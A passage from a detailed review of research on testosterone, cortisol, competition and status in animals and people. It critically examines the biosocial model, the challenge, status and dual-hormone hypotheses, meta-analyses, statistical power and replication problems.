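The more difficult objection is that testosterone had already shaped these men's bodies, their brains and the way other people treated them. Wei is said to have had himself castrated as a young man, after puberty, and prostate patients are usually far older when treatment begins. Zheng He, the Chinese admiral who led fleets as far as East Africa in the early fifteenth century, is a better case in this respect, because his captors castrated him as a boy and he grew up without the testosterone of puberty. But commanding a fleet on an emperor's orders is weaker evidence of a wish for power than murdering one's rivals, and even Zheng He had been exposed to testosterone in the womb and in infancy.

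Castration does not remove every androgen either. The adrenal glands still make DHEA, which human tissues can convert into testosterone. Prostate tumours can grow on this supply, and doctors now often add a drug that blocks it. The human evidence therefore suggests that people can seek power without a normal adult male level of testosterone and, more weakly, that they can do so without the rise at puberty. It cannot show whether a person never exposed to androgens would seek power.

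### Can testosterone's effects evolve separately?

Testosterone's effects differ so much between species that biologists have asked how freely evolution can change them. Michaela Hau set out two hypotheses in a 2007 paper on how testosterone regulates male traits. Under the evolutionary constraint hypothesis, the hormone and the tissues that respond to it form a unit, so selection for more aggression would raise testosterone and bring its other effects too, including less care for the young. Under the evolutionary potential hypothesis, each tissue can gain or lose sensitivity independently, through changes in its receptors or enzymes. A species could then remain aggressive without its aggression depending on testosterone.

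Implant experiments fit the constraint hypothesis best. In dark-eyed juncos, a single implant changed how much males fed their young, how many chicks they fathered outside the pair and how long they lived. The ruff, a wading bird, may be another example. Its males come in three inherited types, two of which carry a large inverted stretch of chromosome and have little testosterone. *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion* describes nearly discrete differences between the types in both aggression and courtship, as if one genetic change had shifted several traits at once. But one of the low-testosterone types still courts females, so the traits do not all change together.

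Most of the comparisons in this section favour the potential hypothesis. Song sparrows stay aggressive in autumn, when testosterone is no longer present in their blood, and redstarts seem to need sex steroids for features of their song but not for defence. In black coucals, the more competitive sex has more receptors in one brain region. Goymann likewise thinks that hormone levels, receptors and the traits they affect are more likely to evolve independently than together.

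The two hypotheses are easier to reconcile than they seem because their evidence covers different spans of time. Experiments with testosterone implants show which effects are linked in a living bird, and those links can constrain evolution for many generations. Differences between species show that evolution can eventually break them.

### Is testosterone necessary?

Testosterone in the blood is not necessary for territorial aggression in adults. Song sparrows fight without it in autumn, and knifefish establish ranks after losing their gonads. Men probably do not need it to want power either, though the evidence for this is a handful of biographies.

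None of these cases shows that an animal can compete without any hormonal control. Winter song sparrows become less aggressive when a drug stops them making estrogen, so a steroid signal appears to continue inside the brain. Rufous-collared sparrows and redstarts defended their territories even with both of testosterone's main routes blocked, but only for about three weeks at most, and the drugs left every other hormone in place. Progesterone and corticosterone could still have affected them, as could neuropeptide Y, a brain chemical that stimulates feeding. Quintana and colleagues report more neuropeptide Y in several brain regions of song sparrows outside the breeding season, and greater activity of its gene in knifefish that have just won a territory. They propose that scarce food in winter raises neuropeptide Y, which then promotes fighting over places to feed.

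All these animals had also developed with the hormones normal for their species. The mice born without aromatase suggest that early estrogen may be necessary for fighting, even in a species whose adults can fight without testosterone from the testes.

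## Testosterone, competition and status in people

In California mice, a pulse of testosterone after a win makes a male more likely to win again. Allan Mazur had proposed a similar loop for people and other primates in 1976. According to his biosocial model of status, high or rising testosterone encourages a man to compete for rank. Winning raises his testosterone, which makes him more ready to defend his new position or try for a higher one. Losing lowers it, so he gives way and avoids further defeats. Mazur and Booth add that testosterone also rises before an expected contest.

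Geniole, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans*, trace the model to male rhesus monkeys, whose testosterone rose markedly after they won fights and fell after they lost. Mazur and Lamb extended the finding to people in 1980, reporting that tennis players' testosterone rose after a decisive victory compared with a defeat. But exercise alone can raise testosterone, so in 1989 Gladue and colleagues used a reaction-time task and decided at random which men would win. The winners still had more testosterone than the losers.

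People usually settle rank without a fight, and Mazur, Welker and Peng (2015), in *Does the Biosocial Model Explain the Emergence of Status Differences in Conversations*, describe how the model would work when they do. Two strangers judge each other's standing from signs such as posture and how much each talks. If one man thinks the other outranks him, he may defer. If neither defers, each behaves dominantly and puts the other under stress, until one relieves it by yielding. Testosterone supports the dominant signals. Mazur and Booth cite a 1974 study of prisoners by Ehrenkranz and colleagues, in which socially dominant but unaggressive men had about as much testosterone as aggressive ones.

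### The challenge hypothesis applied to people

Archer (2006), in *Testosterone and human aggression*, applied the challenge hypothesis to people. He compared the rise in testosterone at puberty to a bird's spring rise to its breeding baseline, so it should support sexual development without making boys more aggressive. Sexual arousal and competition between young men should then briefly raise testosterone further, and these rises should make men more competitive. Testosterone should fall when a man has children to care for. Archer also expected lasting differences between men who put more effort into finding mates and men who put more into raising children, which biologists call different life-history strategies.

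Both the biosocial model and the challenge hypothesis predict that competition raises testosterone and that the rise encourages more competition. Only the biosocial model predicts that the response depends on who wins, so two chess players should differ in testosterone after a game even if it has nothing to do with finding a mate. The challenge hypothesis does not clearly explain why losing should lower testosterone, but it does predict a fall in new fathers. The biosocial model does not account for that fall, since it does not follow a defeat. *Of mice and men* (1998), a commentary published with Mazur and Booth's article, noted that research on people had yet to address how testosterone and status bear on relations between men and women. Archer's version of the challenge hypothesis addresses part of that question.

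The original hypothesis, which was developed for birds, predicts no link between testosterone and rank once social relations are settled. But following Muller and Wrangham's work on chimpanzees, Archer expects aggressively dominant men to have more testosterone because they have won many challenges. A correlation between rank and testosterone in a stable group would therefore support Archer's human version and count against the original.

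The evidence on puberty fits Archer's account fairly well. Mazur and Booth describe two studies of 86 boys aged 9 to 14 that found no correlation between testosterone and aggression. In Sweden, Olweus and colleagues compared 40 delinquent teenagers with 58 high-school students and found only slightly more testosterone in the delinquents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the students, testosterone was more clearly related to how boys said they responded to provocation than to unprovoked fighting, as the challenge hypothesis would suggest, but most of the scales in the study showed no significant relation to testosterone.

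Archer concluded that research supported most of his predictions, although few researchers had set out to test them. Evidence was scarcest on whether a rise in testosterone makes people more aggressive, which Archer called the whole point of the hypothesis in evolutionary terms. He acknowledged that human evidence for this effect was hard to find.

### Winners and losers

Archer also pooled 12 results on how contests affect testosterone. The measure, D, is the difference between winners' and losers' changes in testosterone, in standard deviations. D was 0.31 overall, 0.38 for laboratory contests and 0.05 for sport. Ten years later, Geniole and colleagues pooled 60 results from more than 2,500 people and found a larger effect in sport than in the laboratory.

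| Studies in the later meta-analysis | Results | D | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.31 |
| Outside the laboratory, often sport | 27 | 0.43 | 0.21 to 0.64 |
| In the laboratory | 33 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Competitors determined the result | 36 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.52 |
| Researchers rigged the result | 23 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |

Archer's contrast between laboratory and sport probably came from having too few studies. The new contrast rests on more data, but it poses a problem for the biosocial model. In a real match, the winner may be fitter or more confident than the loser, which could affect his testosterone. As with the mice, only contests rigged so that the winner is chosen at random isolate the effect of winning, and in those the average effect was close to zero.

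People may not care much about winning a laboratory game, whereas athletes care about their results and often have spectators. Geniole and colleagues also describe hockey players whose testosterone rose more after a home victory than after an away one. They also describe a rural Dominican community where male winners had higher testosterone than losers only when they played against another village. These results make the explanation plausible, but researchers did not choose the winner in any of these contests. Among men in laboratory studies, D was 0.15 and statistically significant, so winning may have a small effect on men even when little is at stake.

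The model's prediction that losing lowers testosterone was less well supported. On average, winners' testosterone rose by about 8%, while losers' showed no detectable change, falling by less than 1%. Among men who lost, it did not fall.

The timing of the first saliva sample also made a large difference. When researchers took it more than ten minutes before the contest, D was 0.59, or 0.38 after a correction for possible missing studies. When they took it later, D was 0.09. Geniole and colleagues suggest that testosterone has already risen just before a contest, which makes a winner's further rise harder to detect. That would fit Mazur and Booth's claim about anticipation. Laboratory studies usually took the first sample late, so timing may explain part of the difference between laboratory and sport results.

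Some later work tried to find out when winning matters. Wu, Eisenegger and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of clear and narrow outcomes on testosterone levels in social competition*, tested the idea that a narrow result leaves rank unsettled. A narrow loser might then gain testosterone and try again, while a narrow winner might lose some and avoid a rematch. They had 166 men play Tetris in pairs for 15 minutes, for a trophy and a chocolate bar, and fixed the results. A clear winner saw an opponent's score that was 30% of his own, and a narrow winner saw one just 11 points below his.

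Neither winning nor the margin had a reliable overall effect on testosterone. Narrow wins lowered it by about 9% in men who had above-average cortisol before the game (the next section covers cortisol's role), but Wu and colleagues had not predicted this, and that group included only 18 narrow winners. The men still cared somewhat about the result, since winning improved their mood and narrow losers were less displeased than clear losers.

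Oxford, Tiedtke and colleagues (2017), in *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome*, ran a larger rigged contest in which 326 people competed alone or in pairs against recorded opponents. They again found no general effect of winning. Men who won alone had more testosterone afterwards than men who won in pairs, but neither group differed significantly from the corresponding losers. Before each of the ten rounds, players also chose how loud a blast of noise a losing opponent would hear. Among solo players, losers turned the noise up as the contest went on, while winners turned it down.

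That is the opposite of the submission that the biosocial model predicts after defeat. The losers may have been retaliating, since they heard a blast in eight of the ten rounds. But neither testosterone before the contest nor its change afterwards was consistently related to how loud a blast people chose.

Mazur, Welker and Peng tested the model among strangers establishing who leads, the setting where it would most be expected to apply. They asked 15 groups of three men to talk for ten minutes, and in five of the groups the man the others voted leader won $20. A rank order emerged in 14 groups, according to measures such as speaking time and the judgements of people who watched the recordings. Men's pulses were faster when they spoke than when they listened, and this difference was smaller in high-ranking men, as the model predicts for stress.

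Contrary to prediction, men with more testosterone did not rank higher, and gaining rank did not raise testosterone. In the groups with a prize, rises in testosterone were associated with lower rank, though that result rests on 15 men. Mazur and colleagues suggest that testosterone matters only in serious competition. This is reasonable, and they acknowledge that such a small study could miss a modest effect. But their suggestion narrows the model's scope, because much of everyday status comes from conversations in which little is at stake. If testosterone plays no part in them, something else must determine who leads.

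### How strongly testosterone is related to aggression

*Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* (Geniole, Bird and colleagues, 2020), the meta-analysis mentioned in the opening section, found weak links between testosterone and aggression. It pooled 116 results from about 15,200 people for baseline testosterone and 31 results from about 1,500 people for short-term changes. Squaring the correlation between testosterone and aggression gives the share of the differences in aggression that testosterone statistically accounts for.

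| | Correlation (r) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, everyone | 0.054 | 0.3% |
| Baseline, men | 0.071 | 0.5% |
| Baseline, women | 0.002 | Practically none |
| Change, everyone | 0.108 | 1.2% |
| Change, men | 0.162 | 2.6% |
| Change, women | 0.010 | 0.01% |

A correlation of 0.071 is of little use for judging an individual. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 52 of every 100 men with above-average testosterone would also be above average in aggression, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Poor measurement weakens correlations, so the true relation may be stronger. But even if half the variation in each measure were error, the corrected correlation would be only about 0.14, and testosterone would account for about 2% of the variance in aggression.

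The higher correlation for changes in testosterone fits the challenge hypothesis. In men, though, the difference between the correlations for baseline and change was not statistically significant, and a correction for selective publication reduced the correlation for changes from 0.162 to 0.120. Provocation may also matter. In one experiment that Geniole and colleagues describe, the correlation was 0.16 when the task provoked people and 0.04 when it did not.

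Baseline testosterone was more strongly correlated with aggression in samples that included criminal offenders (r = 0.173) than in others (r = 0.032), but even the higher correlation accounts for only 3% of the variance. In Ehrenkranz's study of prisoners, which Mazur and Booth had cited, the correlation was 0.75, one of the strongest in the collection. The average was 0.054, so this result more likely reflects a small or unusual sample than a relationship that holds for men in general.

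### What the correlations leave open

These correlations cannot show whether testosterone makes people aggressive. Aggression may also affect testosterone, as Mazur and Booth's reciprocal model allows, or a third factor, such as age, may affect both. Testosterone and violent behaviour both peak in the late teens and early twenties and then usually decline, so a sample of men of different ages could show a correlation even if neither caused the other.

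Measuring testosterone before and after a contest does not establish whether the hormone affects behaviour. Suppose a man's testosterone rises when a rival insults him, and ten minutes later he retaliates. The hormone changed first, but a quick temper could have caused both the rise and the retaliation. In *Testosterone and Social Behavior*, a later review, Booth, Granger, Mazur and colleagues call popular beliefs about the hormone inaccurate and recommend models in which testosterone and behaviour affect each other. To test such a model, researchers have to intervene. They can rig contests to test how winning affects testosterone, but to test how testosterone affects behaviour, they have to give people the hormone, as in the experiments covered in a later section.

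Testosterone is also hard to measure accurately. Many studies use saliva because it is easy to collect, but it contains only about a hundredth as much testosterone as blood. The usual kits rely on antibodies, which can bind to the wrong molecule, as may have happened when DHEA was measured in song sparrows. These problems are worst in women, who have much less testosterone to detect, so the correlations near zero in women are weaker evidence of no relation than they seem. The young men in Wu's study averaged 150 picograms per millilitre of saliva, and those in Oxford's averaged 79. Both groups gave samples in the afternoon. The men themselves may have differed, but differences between the laboratories probably explain part of the nearly twofold gap.

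Testosterone falls over the day, which can also distort results. In Oxford's contest, men's average dropped from 79 to 72 during the session, so a "rise after winning" in such a study may just be a smaller fall than the losers'. The correlation between baseline testosterone and aggression was 0.077 when researchers took samples only in the morning and 0.026 when some came from the afternoon. Timing may not explain the difference, because studies of offenders more often used morning samples. When Geniole and colleagues analysed these factors together, only offender status still made a clear difference.

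Selective publication probably makes the whole literature look stronger than it is. Both later meta-analyses used only published studies, most of which were too small to detect the effects they tested for. A study would need about 1,100 participants to have a good chance of detecting the winner effect among men in the laboratory. If the pooled estimates for contests are right, the average study had about a 30% chance of reaching statistical significance. Yet Oxford and colleagues cite a review by Hamilton and colleagues in which 47% of studies found a clear difference between winners and losers, 49% found none and 4% found the reverse.

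The two reviews cover different sets of studies, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. But Geniole and colleagues also found more significant results than expected from the studies' sample sizes. Studies with non-significant results may have gone unpublished, or researchers may have tried several analyses and reported one that gave a significant result. The size of the effect may also vary between settings, which would make this test for missing studies less reliable.

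### The status hypothesis

The correlations between testosterone and aggression might also be weak because testosterone makes people want status without committing them to any particular way of getting it. Eisenegger, Haushofer and Fehr proposed this idea, which researchers call the status hypothesis, in 2011. If they are right, testosterone should encourage threats where threats win rank, and generosity or deference where those do. Combining these settings in one analysis would then give a correlation with aggression close to zero, even if testosterone strongly affected how much people cared about rank.

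Researchers often test this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones. Burnham (2007), in *High-testosterone men reject low ultimatum game offers*, found that men who turned down $5 out of $40 had more testosterone than men who took it. Men with more testosterone also tended to make higher offers, though this was not statistically significant. Both results are consistent with the status hypothesis, because rejecting an insulting offer defends a man's standing and making a generous one may improve it.

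Most such games involve strangers with no rank to defend. *Testosterone promotes either dominance or submissiveness in the Ultimatum Game* (Inoue, Takahashi and colleagues, 2017) reports on 70 members of a Japanese university rugby team, where rank depends entirely on how many years a player has belonged. Each man played as both proposer and responder, dividing 1,000 yen with anonymous teammates. The researchers defined acquiescence as the offer a man made minus the lowest offer he would accept. A man who offered 400 yen but would accept 200 scored 200, which suggests that he was willing to take worse treatment than he gave.

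First-year players averaged 173 yen and fourth-years 26, so juniors yielded more. Players with more testosterone tended to yield more if they were first-, second- or third-years (correlations of 0.40, 0.28 and 0.68) and less if they were fourth-years (−0.40). Only the third-years' correlation, from 13 men, was significant on its own, but the overall difference between the years was also significant. Inoue and colleagues used mass spectrometry, so the antibody problem does not apply to their measurements.

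These results seem to support the status hypothesis well, but some details do not fit. Testosterone was not significantly related to the lowest offer a man would accept, although the researchers had predicted that it would be, based on Burnham's result. The pattern also did not depend on whether a player faced a senior or an equal. If testosterone made juniors defer in order to get on with their seniors, they should have deferred most to seniors.

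Two years later, Inoue, Burriss and colleagues (2023) returned to the team for *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players' status increases*, testing 71 players, 30 of whom had taken part before. Players with more testosterone again yielded less to juniors, but the earlier link between testosterone and deference among juniors did not reappear. Players with more testosterone tended, if anything, to yield less to equals or seniors. Inoue and colleagues accept that the earlier finding about juniors may have been a false positive.

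They also report that the relation between testosterone and yielding reversed between the two waves, and they attribute this to the higher rank that the returning men had gained with seniority. That may be right, but every returning player had moved up two years, so there was no group whose rank had stayed the same. The researchers had also changed how they matched opponents and moved the game from the morning to the afternoon. A comparison between players who rise in rank and players who do not would be much more convincing.

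Inoue and colleagues describe a less encouraging result from another real hierarchy. In an experiment by Siart and colleagues, pairs of high- and low-ranking soldiers divided up 40 minutes of guard duty. Testosterone did not predict how they divided it, regardless of rank. The duty was standing in front of a computer, and the soldiers may not have cared enough about it for the task to reveal a concern for status.

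The status hypothesis can be tested only if researchers decide what wins status before they see the results. Otherwise they can call aggression a defence of rank, generosity a bid for respect and deference a long-term strategy, and no result will count against the hypothesis. In the rugby team, for example, promotion depends only on years of membership, so neither bullying nor yielding can move a first-year player up. Inoue and colleagues suggest that yielding might keep the hierarchy working until the player can benefit from it, but researchers could as easily have predicted that testosterone would make no difference to a player who can only wait.

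Researchers can test the status hypothesis if they first establish, without reference to testosterone, what earns rank in a group. They could ask its members whom they respect and why, or track who rises in rank over a year. If generous members gain standing and selfish ones lose it, the hypothesis predicts that people with more testosterone will be more generous in that group. Finding that they are more selfish would be evidence against it.

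Even a clear success would not show whether people with more testosterone want status for its own sake or only for what it brings, such as friends or a better job. To find out, researchers would have to test whether people still pursue status when it brings them nothing else.

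## Testosterone and cortisol together: the dual-hormone hypothesis

The link between testosterone and dominance in people might also look weak because a second hormone interferes with it. In *Testosterone and cortisol jointly regulate dominance*, Mehta and Josephs (2010) proposed the dual-hormone hypothesis, that people with more testosterone are more dominant only if their cortisol, a stress hormone, is low. If they are right, a sample that mixes people with low and high cortisol will show a weak correlation, even if testosterone has a substantial effect in those with low cortisol.

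The hypothesis is easy to test because laboratories can measure cortisol in the same saliva samples they collect to measure testosterone. Researchers can therefore look for the effect in studies they planned for other purposes, which often have too few participants to detect it.

### Leaders and losers

Mehta and Josephs began with a role-play, described in *Leader emergence and affective empathy* (Vongas, Al Hajj and Fiset, 2020). They randomly assigned male and female students to act as leader or follower, filmed them, and had assistants rate how dominant each student seemed. Students with more testosterone got higher ratings if their cortisol was low, but testosterone made no difference among students with high cortisol.

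In the second study, 57 men competed one on one and then chose whether to compete again. UT Austin's *Stress Hormone Blocks Testosterone's Effects, Study Shows* (2010) reports that among the losers, every man with high testosterone and low cortisol asked for a rematch, while every man with high levels of both hormones declined. The men who declined also lost testosterone after their defeat, as Mazur's biosocial model would predict.

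The split of 100% to 0% rests on very few men. If half of the 57 lost, and the researchers divided the losers at the middle of each hormone's range, each of these two groups had about seven men. High cortisol blocked the relation between testosterone and dominance in the role-play but reversed it in the contest. The reversal appeared mainly after a defeat, although the original hypothesis does not mention winning or losing.

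Josephs later worked on a study of male executives, who gave saliva samples and said how many people reported to them. The Daily Texan (2015), a student newspaper, reports that men with high testosterone were more likely to hold high positions if their cortisol was low. The number of subordinates is a more concrete measure of status than an assistant's rating. But the job could have produced the hormonal profile, because authority may itself lower a man's cortisol, for example by giving him more control over his working day.

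### The hypothesis as an equation

Researchers test the hypothesis with a regression that includes the product of the two hormones:

dominance = b0 + b1·T + b2·C + b3·T·C

They usually standardize testosterone (T) and cortisol (C), so that 0 is the sample's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Collecting the terms that contain T gives the slope on testosterone, which is the change in dominance that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in testosterone:

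slope on testosterone = b1 + b3·C

The same equation can produce both a blocked and a reversed relation between testosterone and dominance, depending on how high cortisol is. Suppose that b1 is 0.10 and b3 is −0.10. The slope is then 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 for a person with low cortisol (C = −1), 0.10 at average cortisol, and zero at high cortisol (C = +1). At C = +2 it is −0.10, so people with more testosterone are less dominant.

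To support the claim that testosterone matters only when cortisol is low, researchers have to show a positive slope at low cortisol and a slope near zero at high cortisol. A negative b3 is not enough, because it also fits other patterns. If b1 were 0.30, the slopes at low and high cortisol would be 0.40 and 0.20, and higher testosterone would predict more dominance at almost every cortisol level. If b1 were zero, the slopes would be 0.10 and −0.10, and higher testosterone would predict less dominance at high cortisol as strongly as it predicted more dominance at low cortisol.

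The slope on cortisol is b2 + b3·T, so a negative b3 could equally mean that testosterone changes the effect of cortisol. We cannot tell from the data which hormone modifies the other, so any argument that cortisol is the modifier has to rest on biology.

### How cortisol might restrain testosterone

Grebe, Del Giudice and colleagues (2019) explain in *Testosterone, Cortisol, and Status-Striving Personality Features* that prolonged stress suppresses the reproductive system at several points. CRH, the hormone that starts the stress response, inhibits the release of the pituitary hormones that stimulate the testes. Cortisol and related hormones make the pituitary less responsive and may also act on the testes directly. Knight, Morales and colleagues add in *The Causal Effect of Testosterone on Men's Competitive Behavior* that cortisol can oppose testosterone's action in its target tissues and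 reduce the number of androgen receptors there.

Lower testosterone release cannot by itself explain what Mehta and Josephs found. If cortisol only reduced testosterone release, a stressed man would have less testosterone, and a saliva test would detect the drop. But the hypothesis concerns people whose testosterone and cortisol are both high. Cortisol must therefore weaken the effect of testosterone already in the blood, or change behaviour in some other way.

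One such way is through caution. Mehta (2014) links high cortisol with stress and inhibition, and low cortisol with relaxation and a readiness to approach. A man with high cortisol might want to win back his standing but be too anxious to ask for a rematch. According to UT Austin, Josephs's evolutionary explanation is that competing for rank or mates during an emergency could get an animal killed.

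Some of these links have direct experimental support. Animals court and mate less when researchers raise their stress hormones for long periods. Grebe and colleagues also cite a 1986 experiment by Wingfield and Silverin in which corticosterone made birds less territorial, apparently without changing their testosterone. This is good evidence that a stress hormone can restrain competition, but it could do so regardless of how much testosterone an animal has. Such an effect would be a negative b2 in the equation, which is not what the hypothesis claims. It is still an inference that ordinary differences in resting cortisol between healthy people are large enough to blunt testosterone's action in the brain.

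Other evidence suggests the opposite. Brief stress may leave mating behaviour unchanged or even increase it. Vongas and colleagues note that stress can also raise men's testosterone, because adrenaline stimulates its release. In dark-eyed juncos, males with testosterone implants had more corticosterone than controls and responded more strongly to stress. Ketterson and Nolan suggested that corticosterone supplies energy for the extra singing and ranging that testosterone promotes. If so, animals with high levels of both hormones might compete hardest, and b3 would be positive. The physiology makes an interaction plausible but does not clearly predict its direction.

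### What the published tests add up to

*A meta-analytical evaluation of the dual-hormone hypothesis* (Dekkers, Agelink and colleagues, 2019) pooled 49 results on status, dominance, risk taking, aggression and psychopathy from 33 studies with 8,538 participants. The interaction between testosterone and cortisol was in the predicted direction and statistically significant, but very small (r = −0.061, p = 0.026), accounting for less than 0.4% of the variation in behaviour. Separate analyses of testosterone's slopes at low and high cortisol were consistent with this result.

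The estimate roughly matches the pattern Mehta and Josephs proposed. If b3 is −0.06 and b1 is 0.05, close to the average correlation between baseline testosterone and aggression in the previous section, the slope on testosterone is 0.11 at low cortisol and −0.01 at high cortisol. So even if the hypothesis is right, testosterone would account for only about 1% of the variation in behaviour among people with low cortisol.

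Niazi (2026), in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, describes the results behind this average as varying substantially in both direction and size. Niazi also reports that effects were strongest for direct measures of status and stronger in men than in women, but Dekkers and colleagues found that the difference between outcomes was not significant. They also found signs of publication bias and of flexible analysis that had made results look more significant than they were. The average effect had a p value of 0.026, so a small amount of either could account for all of it.

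Grebe and colleagues separately reviewed 55 published effects, of which about 20 were significant in the predicted direction. They examined these with a p-curve, which shows how small the significant p values are. When an effect is real and studies are large enough, very small values predominate. Even studies with only a 30% chance of detecting an effect should have 43% of their significant p values below 0.01. The p values in the dual-hormone studies were spread much more evenly, and the estimated chance of detection was 16%, with a 90% confidence interval from 5% to 44%. The analysis could not determine whether the published results reflected a real effect.

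They then analyzed their own unpublished results from seven earlier studies, which had measured both hormones in a total of 718 people, along with traits such as social dominance, unwillingness to submit, competitiveness and risk taking. None of the studies was designed to test the dual-hormone hypothesis, so nobody had a reason to withhold a disappointing result. The average interaction was 0.02 in both sexes, slightly against the prediction, and it was not significant for any single trait. The strongest interaction in men came from a dominance questionnaire given to 40 rugby players, and it was also in the opposite direction to the one predicted (0.28).

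Most of these measures were questionnaires, and people may not know, or may not admit, how dominant they are. Grebe and colleagues partly addressed this problem with one sample in which romantic partners had also rated the participants. The average interactions were close to zero for those ratings too. About a quarter of the significant published effects also relied on self-reports, so defenders of the hypothesis cannot count those effects as support while dismissing contrary results because they came from questionnaires.

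### How many people a test needs

A study needs roughly (2.8/r)² people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level. For r = 0.06, that is about 2,200 people. The table shows how likely smaller studies are to detect an effect of this size.

| People in the study | Chance of a significant result if r = 0.06 |
|---|---|
| 57 (the rematch study by Mehta and Josephs) | 7% |
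| 259 (the average study pooled by Dekkers and colleagues) | 16% |
| 718 (all seven samples of Grebe and colleagues) | 36% |
| 1,000 | 47% |
| 2,200 | 80% |

A study of 57 people would produce a significant result 5% of the time even if there were no effect, so it can hardly distinguish a true effect of this size from none. In a sample that small, a correlation must be at least about 0.26 to reach significance, more than four times the pooled estimate. Small studies with significant results therefore exaggerate the effect, and researchers who use the exaggerated figure to plan their next study recruit too few people again.

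Grebe and colleagues consider their combined sample large enough to detect a range of plausible effects, and their null result does count against a substantial one. But a single test on 718 people would miss an effect of 0.06 about two times in three. Their recommended sample of about 400 people also assumes a larger effect, an interaction that explains 2% of the variation, which is more than five times what the meta-analysis found.

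Poor measurement makes the problem worse, because the product of two noisy measurements is noisier than either. If 70% of the variation in each hormone reading reflects lasting differences between people, and the two hormones are unrelated, only about 49% of the variation in their product does. The true interaction would then be about 0.09 instead of 0.06. This is a fair point in the hypothesis's favour, but it assumes that selective publication did not produce the 0.06.

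### How many ways to run the test

A researcher testing the hypothesis has to make many choices. She can use baseline levels of both hormones, changes in both, or a mixture (three options). She can analyse men alone or everyone, pick one of two measures of behaviour, keep or drop extreme readings, and include or leave out a third factor such as winning. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible analyses. If there were no effect and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant would be over 90%. The analyses overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%. An honest researcher can get a false positive this way, since each choice is easy to defend on its own.

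Grebe and colleagues describe two studies of the ultimatum game that show how flexibly results can be interpreted. In one, people with high baseline testosterone and falling cortisol were more likely to reject unfair offers. In the other, people with rising testosterone and falling cortisol were more likely to accept them. Both results could count as support for the hypothesis if rejecting and accepting an unfair offer are both ways of seeking status. The first study found no such effect for changes in testosterone, and the second found none for baseline levels.

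### A test in wild rock hyraxes

Animal studies at least do not rely on questionnaires. Goll, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *The interaction between cortisol and testosterone predicts leadership*, studied five groups of wild rock hyraxes, small mammals that live in colonies among rocks. They measured both hormones in hair, which reflects levels over a long period. They defined the leader as the first animal to reach a feeding place, leave the den in the morning, or approach a loudspeaker playing the screams of a pup. Going first exposes a hyrax to predators.

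The interaction was negative in nearly all their models, as predicted. Animals with more testosterone were more likely to lead if their cortisol was low and less likely if it was high. The consistency is impressive, but each model covered only 6 to 25 animals, with many observations of the same individuals. One model used six terms, for weight, hormones and their combinations, to explain the behaviour of six males.

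The two hormones were also positively correlated. Among males, one accounted for 71% of the variation in the other, so few males can have had high testosterone and low cortisol. With a correlation this strong, a curved relation between testosterone and leading can look like an interaction between testosterone and cortisol. The animals most likely to lead also mostly had low or intermediate testosterone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a bold, high-testosterone leader.

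The study is better evidence about risk taking than about rank, because going first is not the same as being dominant. Female hyraxes differ little in rank, and the more dominant ones have less testosterone. Goll and colleagues also acknowledge that going first could affect the hormones instead of the other way round.

*Hair Cortisol and Testosterone Concentrations in Relation to Maturity and Breeding Status* reports a related pattern in feral horses. Among males with low cortisol, breeding stallions had much more testosterone than bachelors, and the gap was smaller among males with high cortisol. This may only be because cortisol lowers testosterone production, which could happen without the two hormones interacting in their effects on behaviour.

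### Power posing

The combination of high testosterone and low cortisol became famous through a different claim, that people could produce it by changing their posture. In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap had 42 people hold either two expansive poses or two cramped ones, for a minute each. They reported that testosterone rose and cortisol fell after the expansive poses, and that the opposite happened after the cramped ones. People who had held expansive poses also felt more powerful and were more willing to gamble.

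Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people, who held the poses for longer. Those in expansive poses again said they felt more powerful, but the poses did not produce the changes in testosterone and cortisol that the original study had reported, and they did not affect risk taking. In 2016 Carney wrote that she no longer believed the effects were real.

The dual-hormone hypothesis concerns how testosterone and cortisol relate to behaviour, not whether posture can change their levels, so this failure does not refute it. The failure shows how easily a sample of a few dozen people can produce a neat result for both hormones.

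### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly extended the hypothesis to new outcomes instead of repeating the original tests in larger samples. Donovan and Corpuz (2025), in *The dual-hormone hypothesis and first-time fathers' relationship satisfaction at 3 months postpartum*, predicted that, among 220 new fathers, those with high testosterone and low cortisol would be the least happy with their partners. Those men were the happiest, though the interaction was not quite significant (−0.13, p = 0.06). They stress that the effect was small and its interpretation speculative, but they still take it as evidence that the hypothesis applies to relationships. If a result opposite to their prediction also supports the hypothesis, their test could not have counted against it.

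In *The role of subjective distress in contextualizing testosterone-cortisol coupling*, McAfee, Josephs and colleagues (2026) measured both hormones in 115 men and 49 women around a single ten-second exposure to air rich in carbon dioxide, which causes breathlessness and sometimes panic. A few days later, the participants gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of others. Among men whom the gas had distressed at least an average amount, those with high testosterone and low cortisol at the first session reported more stress and fear at the second.

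That is a strange result for a profile that is supposed to mark relaxed, confident people. Vongas and colleagues had similarly found, contrary to expectation, that 96 men felt more distress at another person's pain when their testosterone rose and their cortisol fell. McAfee and colleagues say that they use the hypothesis's name for the hormonal pattern and are not testing dominance. But as researchers apply the name to studies of fear, empathy and marriage, a count of "dual-hormone effects" becomes less informative about rank.

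Barel, Cohen and Mahagna (2026, *Gonadal hormones and impulsivity facets*) found that estradiol's links with impulsivity varied most with circumstances. Testosterone was related to perseverance at higher levels of anxiety. They tested two hormones, two modifying factors and four kinds of impulsivity in 197 people, which makes 16 possible interactions, and did not correct for the number of tests. With 16 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 56%.

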